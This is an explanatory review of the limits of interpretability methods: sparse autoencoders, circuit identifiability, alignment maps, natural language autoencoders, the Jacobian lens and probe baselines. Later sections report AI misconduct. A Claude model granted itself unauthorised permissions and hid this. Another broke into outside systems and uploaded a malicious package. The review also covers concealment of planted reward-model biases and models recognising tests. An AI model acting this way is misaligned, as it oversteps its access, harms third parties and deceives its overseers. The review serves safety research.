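The unmatched features had lower description scores on average, but many were still interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a good description score, and the other SAE had nothing similar. If researchers kept only the features that appear in most runs, they would discard some good ones.

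Some choices make SAEs more stable. Longer training increased the overlap. Overlap was also higher with the older training method, which penalises the total strength of the features, than with the newer TopK method, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% overlap using the older method and smaller SAEs. But overlap fell as the SAEs grew, and researchers want large SAEs in the hope of capturing more of the model.

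Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a full list of the features a model uses. This limits what anyone can infer if an SAE has no feature for deceit, for example, because a second SAE trained with a different seed might have one. Individual neurons don't have this particular problem, because they are part of the model and stay the same however often someone analyses it.

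### Forty-five thousand explanations of a tiny network

Causal interventions should do better than probes and SAEs because they test what the network uses. They greatly reduce the number of possible explanations, but often leave more than one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could in principle determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using a network small enough that they could list every candidate circuit.

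The task was XOR, a logic function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

| First input | Second input | Either (OR) | Both (AND) | Exactly one (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A network can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, in several ways. It could compute OR and AND, then answer 1 if OR is on and AND is off. Or it could check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and answer 1 if it finds either. These methods always give the same answers but use different intermediate values. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate values are on in the first method and off in the second.

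The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so that its activation over the four rows of the table is 0, 1, 1 and 2. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Both descriptions are accurate. The choice limits how one can read the next layer, and the researchers kept only readings that remained consistent all the way to the output. This left an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

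Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested for a match with interchange interventions. For example, suppose the algorithm that uses OR and AND runs on the inputs (0, 0), but its OR value is replaced with the one from (1, 0). OR is now on and AND is off, so the algorithm should output 1. The same swap is made in the network by running it on (0, 0) and copying in the activations from (1, 0) for the neurons that supposedly hold OR. If the network also outputs 1, it passes for this pair of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. The team tried only two algorithms, and each scored 100%, at a total of 159 different places in the network.

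The raw counts overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate explanations. But two different algorithms both got a perfect score, which is harder to dismiss. The researchers repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

When the researchers trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations for each function fell, at least up to four functions. A language model is far larger, which might make the problem worse, but it also has to fit an enormous number of tasks into its parameters, so it may have fewer alternative explanations for each one. Nobody can check this by listing all the circuits in a language model, but the researchers did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network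 that told handwritten zeros from ones and was somewhat larger than the logic networks.

### Better questions can rule explanations out

Choosing the simplest explanation is a natural reply. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small example in which it doesn't help. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B. The output is 1 if either node is 1. To test a circuit, set every node outside it to 0 and see whether the output still equals X. Write p for the share of inputs that are 1. The error rates are

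- A alone: 0
- B alone: 0
- A and B together: 0
- neither: p

Three circuits fit the evidence perfectly. The two simplest are mirror images of each other, so we can't choose between them by simplicity. Both are wrong because the network uses two routes.

A more specific intervention, setting A to 1 while X is 0, rules out "B alone". The real network outputs 1, but under that explanation node A has no effect, so the output should be 0. Setting B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. In general, adding a question to a test can only shrink the set of explanations that predict every answer correctly.

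This is a simple example of the self-repair problem, in which the intervention to try is obvious. In a large model, backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that expose them is still an open problem.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Another weakness of interchange interventions is that in large networks they usually depend on a trained alignment map, because researchers rarely know which neurons hold an algorithm's intermediate values. The map converts an activation into a new set of numbers, some of which stand for those values. The researcher swaps these numbers and converts the result back. Most researchers require the map to be linear, although a linear map could miss concepts that lie along curves.

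In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without that restriction, and under certain assumptions, some alignment map will fit any algorithm to any network perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, that every layer can still lead to any output, that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network performs the task correctly.

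If every input produces different activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activations and look up the value that the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, it can choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map itself is then implementing the algorithm, so a perfect score is not evidence of how the network works.

The team showed that this can happen in practice. They used the task from the GPT-2 small study, in which a model must complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Their algorithm finds which of the two names is repeated and answers with the other. They trained flexible maps on Pythia models of several sizes whose parameters were still random. None of these models could do the task, yet the algorithm scored 100% as an explanation of every one.

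The proof guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and the map it describes is extremely overfitted. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it performed badly. A map that had captured a general procedure should have worked on the new names too. Predicting new kinds of cases is therefore a much stronger test than scoring well on cases like those in the training data.

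Requiring a linear map also helps. In the largest model the researchers tested, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Even linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself, so part of their score may come from the map rather than the model. The researchers found no principled rule for how flexible a map should be. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

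### Three accounts of the same networks

These problems also arise when careful researchers study a simple network by hand. There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and doing any two of these shuffles in a row has the same effect as a single shuffle from the set. Mathematicians call this set a group. Several teams trained small networks with one hidden layer to take two shuffles and name the combined one, then tried to work out how the networks did it.

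*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, gave the earliest account. Each shuffle can be written as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two shuffles. The paper proposed that the network turns its inputs into such matrices, multiplies them and converts the product back into a shuffle. It gave four lines of evidence and showed that the Fourier method for modular addition was a special case of this procedure.

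Later that year, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander and colleagues, offered a different account of the same model and task. On this view, a neuron corresponds to a family of shuffles, such as all those that move the second object to the fourth place. The neuron's two inputs cancel when the answer belongs to that family. When they don't cancel, the neuron raises the scores of all the shuffles outside the family. Stander and colleagues supported this account with causal interventions.

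*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described the neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account omitted how the network carried out the multiplication. The family account left many weights undetermined, and some values for those weights would have produced a network that failed.

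Wu and colleagues noticed a structure that both accounts had missed. In the main case, the weights contain five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and each shuffle's matrix rearranges these points. The network has one neuron for each pair of points, or 5 × 5 = 25. This structure also explained why networks in the earliest study learned one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, though the two seemed equally complex. The less common type needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

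To test whether their account was complete, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof. They used it to build an idealised network and calculated how far the right answer's score exceeded the highest wrong answer's score. They then calculated the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 10 points and the difference can change that lead by at most 4, the real network must also choose the right answer. The share of input pairs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give its exact accuracy, but a good explanation should give a close estimate with less computation.

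The researchers tried this on 100 networks. For 45 of them, the account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time it took to check every pair. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. On inspection, many of those networks did not have the structure the researchers had described. Their best proof based on the family account guaranteed nothing for any network.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' causal interventions on a network that the family account could not fit, and the results were similar in direction to the earlier ones. An intervention result that contradicts an explanation is strong evidence against it, but one that agrees with it may be weak support, because rival explanations may predict the same result. Proofs have the opposite weakness, since a failed proof may mean only that some of its estimates were too cautious. The method also has limited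 reach. Even for these small networks, doing a task that mathematicians understand completely, the best account so far covers only about half of them.

### Standards of evidence, and whether there has to be one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state in advance which behaviour they want to explain, on which inputs, and what kinds of explanation they would accept. They would then report how much the explanation gets wrong, how it compares with alternatives such as random networks, and how much it changes when they repeat the work. For example, if a researcher repeats a circuit search on 100 resampled sets of prompts, an attention head that appears in the circuit 98 times is a much more reliable finding than one that appears 55 times. A single published diagram would not show this difference.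 If several circuits fit equally well, the researcher would publish all of them.

Much of this takes little computation. Twenty random copies are enough to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, since 1/21 is just under it. The model doesn't have to be retrained, and for large models there are quicker controls, such as randomising one block of layers or shuffling the labels. The proposal exempts exploratory work, which aims to come up with ideas rather than test them. Barez and colleagues describe a wider call in the field for claims that other researchers can reproduce and could, in principle, prove false.

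Some of these failures are specific to one method and can be fixed by improving it, as the more stable SAEs show. However, many of the improvements so far, including random baselines and limits on how flexible a probe can be, are statistical precautions that people invented one method at a time. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) proposes treating explanations more modestly, as summaries of a complicated function, much as an average summarises a population. This works for describing what a model does, but not for claiming that a particular component carries out a particular step, because that claim is about what would happen if someone changed the component.

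There may also be nothing wrong with having several explanations. Physicists can describe the motion of a planet with Lagrange's equations or with Hamilton's. The two start from different quantities but predict the same orbit, so physicists don't have to decide which one is correct. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. People who want an explanation in order to predict or control a model can judge it by how well it helps them do that. In the group-operations case, the two earlier accounts turned out to be partial descriptions of one structure.

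This defence works when the explanations agree on everything people plan to use them for. The two formulations of mechanics agree on every prediction, but "A alone" and "B alone" agree only as long as nobody changes the network. A developer who believed "A alone" and deleted A to remove the behaviour would find that B still produced it.

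## Does a readable label or sentence show what a model is thinking?

Interpretability results are often presented in words, such as the label "deception" for a feature or a sentence about what a model is planning. Choosing those words is a further step of interpretation, and the words can be wrong even when the pattern in the activations is real.

A person or a language model names an SAE feature based on what the passages that activate it most strongly appear to have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system from the research group EleutherAI that uses language models to write and evaluate feature descriptions.

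The passages that most activate a neuron may have several things in common, and which one stands out depends on the text the researcher searched. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They often saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but when they searched a different collection of text, the same neuron could seem to stand for a different concept. Each collection covered only a narrow slice of the sentences people might write, so part of the pattern came from the collection rather than the neuron. They advised researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets.

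### A feature called "deception"

Suppose that a feature is most active on passages about fraud, spies and unfaithful husbands, and a language model names it "deception". The feature might track deception as a topic, fiction in which characters deceive each other, or the model's own act of deceiving its user. These possibilities predict different activity:

| Input | Topic of deception | Fiction about deception | The model's own deception |
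|---|---|---|---|
| A news report on a fraud trial | active | inactive | inactive |
| A novel in which a spy lies | active | active | inactive |
| A model falsely reports that its code passed the tests | inactive | inactive | active |

Ordinary text contains plenty of news reports and novels but very few examples like the one in the last row, which is the one a safety researcher cares about. The usual way of scoring descriptions would give the name "deception" a high score for correctly predicting activity on reports of fraud, even if the feature stayed inactive every time the model lied. When Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, they warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

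A label is more convincing when researchers can also see the behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview inserted code to give itself permission to edit something it should not have had access to, then hid what it had done and described this as tidying up. Features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time. The labels fit what the model did, but they are weaker evidence of why it did it, because code that looks like a cover-up might activate both features whatever the reason for writing it.

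### Turning an activation into sentences

In the same case, another tool, part of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), described the model's action as a "cleanup to avoid detection". An NLA writes sentences about an activation instead of choosing from a fixed list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, which Anthropic published in May 2026.

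An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both models to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the one rebuilt from the text. Researchers report the result as variance explained, the same score they use for SAEs.

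This objective does not reward text for being true, or even readable. If the verbaliser wrote "violin" whenever an activation concerned tax law, and the reconstructor learned to turn "violin" back into an activation about tax law, the pair would still score well. In early experiments, some NLAs got better at reconstruction while their text became garbled.

To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on examples. They give Claude Opus 4.5 text that breaks off partway and ask it to imagine which features a language model would use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce descriptions like these from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. This alone brings the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4. Training on the reconstruction objective, with a penalty that helps keep the text readable, then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

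Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the text became more informative as reconstruction improved. They used five tests in which they could work out what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they tried, though sometimes only slightly. On one test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. They also looked for a private code by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French before giving it to the reconstructor. Reconstruction got only a little worse, so the words' ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

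### Invented details

The text that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces is often false in its ordinary meaning. When the prompt was a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, the NLA for Opus 4.6 quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses this as its example of a hallucination and calls such errors the method's most important limitation.

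On ordinary text, 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of its claims about people or other named entities and 24% of its claims about specific details. Its mistakes were usually related to the text's subject. For example, its explanation of a text about Korean historical records included a real chronicle that the text hadn't mentioned. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers looked for repeated themes. This helps with random errors, but it wouldn't expose a consistent bias, such as one the verbaliser had learned from Claude's original guesses.

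*How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, a 2026 study from the MATS research training programme, examined how much the starting guesses matter. The researchers trained NLAs on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tampered with the guesses. In one experiment, they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. Training removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping to rebuild anything.

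The results were worse when they asked Claude to make every statement false. The NLA that started from these false statements ended with a variance explained of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible. The normal NLA's share was 7.6%, down from 21% before the reconstruction training. Two NLAs can therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well even when one produces about ten times as many plausible claims as the other.

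One likely reason is that the score depends mostly on a few accurate words. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to make everything up. An NLA trained to write only the final paragraph, the one about that last word, scored 0.67. The other paragraphs, where a reader would look for the model's plans or suspicions, hardly affected the score. This was a small model with limited training data, and the much more accurate NLA for Opus 4.6 may be harder to mislead. But that NLA explained less of the variance, 0.61, which is further evidence that the score doesn't measure accuracy.

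All these accuracy figures concern statements about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. Reading the input does not show whether a statement such as "the model suspects a test" is true. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might infer a likely thought from the subject matter instead of reading it from the activation. A linear probe is much less able to do this. The verbaliser may also omit information that the activation holds but a model cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

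### Words a model is ready to produce

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool with much less freedom to invent things. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of single words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built it by measuring what happens to a model's later output when an activation changes very slightly. For each layer they computed

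J = average of ∂f/∂h

where h is an activation at that layer and f is a final-layer activation at the same token or a later one. The symbol ∂f/∂h stands for a grid of numbers, called a Jacobian, that records how much each number in f changes when each number in h does. The average covers many token positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own last step, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score.

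Averaging over a thousand prompts mostly removes effects that depend on one prompt. A small push in some direction might make "yes" more likely only because the prompt asks a yes-or-no question, and that effect mostly disappears, but a direction that makes "soccer" more likely in many contexts remains. The list therefore shows the words that an activation, on average, makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The logit lens, which Aghzal and colleagues used on their web agent, skips J and treats every layer as if it were the last one.

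The lists can contain steps of a calculation that never appear in the output. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "nine" highly in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

They also changed the internal representations they had read. When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" ranked highly in the readout just before the answer. They swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

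In a further experiment, the researchers split a fuller representation of each concept into two parts. One part was a combination of a few J-lens directions and held only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping that part alone succeeded in 59% of trials, while swapping the other part succeeded in 5%. The researchers call the set of such combinations the J-space.

### A workspace or a working memory?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space resembles a global workspace. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that most of the brain's processes run outside awareness, and that people become aware of something when it enters a shared space that many of those processes can read. They list several similarities: a model can report what is in the J-space, hold a concept there on request, reason with it and use it for many tasks, while most of its processing happens elsewhere. They take no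 position on whether the model has experiences.

Anthropic's publicity drew attention to the comparison with human minds. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the research paper, but noted that the company did not call its models conscious. *J-Space*, an independent explainer on Hugging Face, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

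In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, found "several points of close similarity" between the J-space and the human workspace. Their commentary was not wholly independent of the research, because they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the Anthropic researchers. The researchers were still revising their report, partly in response to these exchanges.

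Anthropic also asked an interpretability researcher for an outside review. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* accepts a more modest claim, that models have a kind of working memory where they store intermediate results for later steps. The reviewer was especially convinced by experiments that swapped these intermediate results in multi-step questions. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to get from champagne to France and from France to Paris. Replacing "France" with another country inside the model changed the answer, although "France" appeared in neither the question nor the answer. In the middle layers, swapping the country worked better than swapping the capital, which is hard to explain if "France" just points in nearly the same direction as "Paris". The results were less clear when the reviewer reproduced the experiment on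 an open model, where the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

On this view, the J-lens gives a rough picture of the working memory. It covers only concepts that fit in one token, and according to the review, it is likely to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. It shows which intermediate results a model holds but not how the model computed them. A commenter on the review tested the lens on a model that silently followed hidden hints. The lens raised no false alarms on the control inputs, but the commenter could not show that it detected the behaviour better than a simple method based on word counts.

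Later versions of the J-lens fixed some of its errors. In the early layers, the J-lens often lists fragments and symbols unrelated to the prompt. *R-lens* (2026) showed that these layers do hold concepts a model could put into words. Its method treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as constants during the calculation, so fewer errors build up on the way back from the last layer. On the name "Jordan" in a question about Michael Jordan, the R-lens listed "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens did not list it until layer 20. On "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at about layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. So a word's absence from a J-lens list is poor evidence that the concept is absent from the model. In most of the models tested, removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate step also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction, which suggests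 that the R-lens lists are closer to what the model uses.

The J++ lens, announced in October by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, combines this improvement with two others. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. It also filters out spurious words. On questions with known intermediate steps, it found those steps more reliably than either of the earlier lenses. Filtering is somewhat risky when nobody knows the right answer, because it makes every list of words look more sensible, whether or not the list is right.

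The J-lens may also work poorly on small models. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the simpler logit lens did better at every layer. The test used 30 text sequences, then 150, while the original work used about 1,000.

### Reading motives after a break-in

These tools have already provided evidence about real harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were solving hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's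 database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic took this at face value and said the model appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

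The September investigators compared the model's written reasoning with its activations in two ways. An NLA produced text suggesting "this is real" for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning called the environment simulated. They also used the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Anthropic concluded that this "weakly" suggested a gap between what the model wrote and its internal state.

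That caution seems right. The 19% figure came without a matching control, such as how often the NLA produces the same text when a model really is in a simulation. The websites were also real, so an NLA that described a payment page as "real" might have been picking up the page's contents rather than a conclusion the model had reached about it. As with the "deception" example, the activations may contain a topic without the model holding a belief about it.

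The investigators also looked for signs that the model was making excuses. When Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions by insisting that its actions were harmless, NLA text repeatedly mentioned rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic pointed out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the phrase may simply describe the answer.

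Stronger evidence came from experiments that didn't use activations. The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was dealing with real systems for about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence in isolation but misread it in context. This supports Anthropic's finding of biased reasoning and doesn't depend on any claim about a hidden belief.

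Another experiment bears more directly on what the model knew. The investigators returned to the point where it was about to commit to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, which looks reckless. When they instead added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, it stopped uploading by that route every time. If the model had already been certain that the systems were real, being told so should have made little difference. But a model that had been relying on an excuse would also stop once the excuse was gone. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence about how the model responded to new information than about what it believed.

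Anthropic placed the most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It was less certain about the internal readouts.

### Telling a reading from a guess

Researchers can test an explanation by using it to change the model's behavior, which will usually fail if the explanation merely sounds right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the carrot couplet, where NLA text suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the text, changed related words to match, turned both versions into activations with the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The edit may have worked simply because adding a direction for "mouse"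 makes that word more likely. The outside reviewer of the J-lens raised the same objection to experiments that steer a model's sense of being in a test.

An intervention is more persuasive when the edit doesn't mention the behaviour it is supposed to change. In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and applied the difference at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. The edit contained no numbers, so it probably didn't work by promoting particular words. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

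Researchers can also change the prompt and check whether the reading changes as expected. NLA text mentioned being in an evaluation on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote 11 sets of test prompts to seem more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same for all 11, though some differences were within the noise. This supports using the rate to compare prompts, but not to measure how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. The measure also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

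Agreement between methods helps most when the methods can fail in different ways. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculator tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. NLA text indicated that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and fallen back on that answer, and a graph of the features behind the output showed the same thing. The NLA text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. By contrast, the NLA and the template lens in the Mythos 5 investigation read activations from the same transcript, so the same web pages could have caused errors in both.

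The most demanding test is to predict something that nobody has yet looked for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such conversation, NLA text referred to Russian before the word "vodka", the only apparent cue in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. They then searched the data and found such examples.

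Gurnee and colleagues predicted that if a model reasons with the same representations it uses to report its thoughts, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. They trained a model to state ethical principles when asked to pause and reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations without any pause, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new concepts from its J-space. The reviewer was impressed by the technique but thought several other theories could have led to the same experiment.

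A hidden motive is harder to check because there is usually no independent record of it. To get around this, researchers can plant a motive in a model and test whether an auditor finds it. In one such exercise, Anthropic reported that the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and less than 3% without one.

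## Do internal methods beat simpler ones at practical tasks?

The NLA's success rate at finding a planted motive looks good mainly because auditors without an NLA did much worse. Their result is a baseline, which is what people can achieve without the method being tested. Success rates are hard to interpret without one. A detector built from a model's activations might catch 95% of harmful requests, but there is little reason to use it if another language model catches 97% by reading the requests.

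Internal methods also tend to need more compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end chips for the main stage of training an NLA on Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, and an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. Alternatives that need less compute include rewording a prompt, fine-tuning the model (training it further on chosen examples) and reading its written reasoning. A plain linear probe also uses activations, but it takes very little compute to train and run. A more elaborate method is worth the extra compute only where these simpler ones do worse.

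### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then tested whether they helped with a task that other people cared about. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes the task, which was to detect harmful intent in a user's request, even inside a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards).

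The team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar inputs. A linear probe can draw on every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental cues in its training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features is less able to do this. If those features really represented harmful intent, the probe should keep working when the wording changed.

The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. The linear probe's AUC on these unfamiliar prompts was above 0.999. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on new prompts similar to the training data, but they did distinctly worse than the linear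 probe on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

The SAEs' reconstructions of the activations also left out some information that was useful for detecting harmful intent. When the team trained linear probes on these reconstructions instead of the original activations, the AUC on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAEs trained on chat data.

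The linear probe was almost perfect, so the SAEs could at best have tied with it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gave SAEs a better chance by testing them in conditions that are hard for ordinary probes, such as scarce examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. SAE-based probes won on some individual datasets. The researchers then combined several classifiers into one, since a method that usually loses on its own can still contribute something the others lack. Adding SAE-based classifiers brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly seemed to help at first, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

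SAEs also did poorly at steering. Wu and colleagues (2025) built AxBench, a benchmark in which researchers amplify a feature for a concept such as "cake" and a language model judges the resulting text. Simple baselines did better than SAEs, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Smith and colleagues cite this result, along with poor results from using SAEs to remove knowledge from models, to explain why they cut back their SAE research. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat other methods, though they did not consider any one failure decisive.

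One possible reason for the failures is that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features behind them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Features in a language model may differ from these artificial ones.

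### Finding what nobody was looking for

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues with one part of the project. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed such differences before running the tests, so the SAEs contributed to the linear probe's success.

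*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a later essay from the DeepMind team, concludes from this and similar cases that when researchers know what they are looking for, training a probe or computing a steering vector from examples usually works better than using an SAE. But an SAE needs no labelled examples, so it can find things that nobody thought to look for. The team recommends starting any project with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and trying more complicated ones only when those fail.

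One of the essay's main examples is a success for internal methods, though not for SAEs. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The alternative, making the tests realistic enough to fool the model, is very difficult. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs could not improve on it.

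Claims that an internal method led to a discovery also need a comparison with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in datasets without using an SAE, by looking at which ordinary texts scored highest on a linear probe. To measure whether an internal method helps people discover more, researchers need a test case where they know the answer but the person or program searching for it does not.

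### The search for a planted motive

Auditing games, which are searches for a planted flaw, provide such cases. In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025, the flaw involved reward models, which automatically score a model's answers during training. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four human teams worked out that the model was trying to get high scores from reward models.

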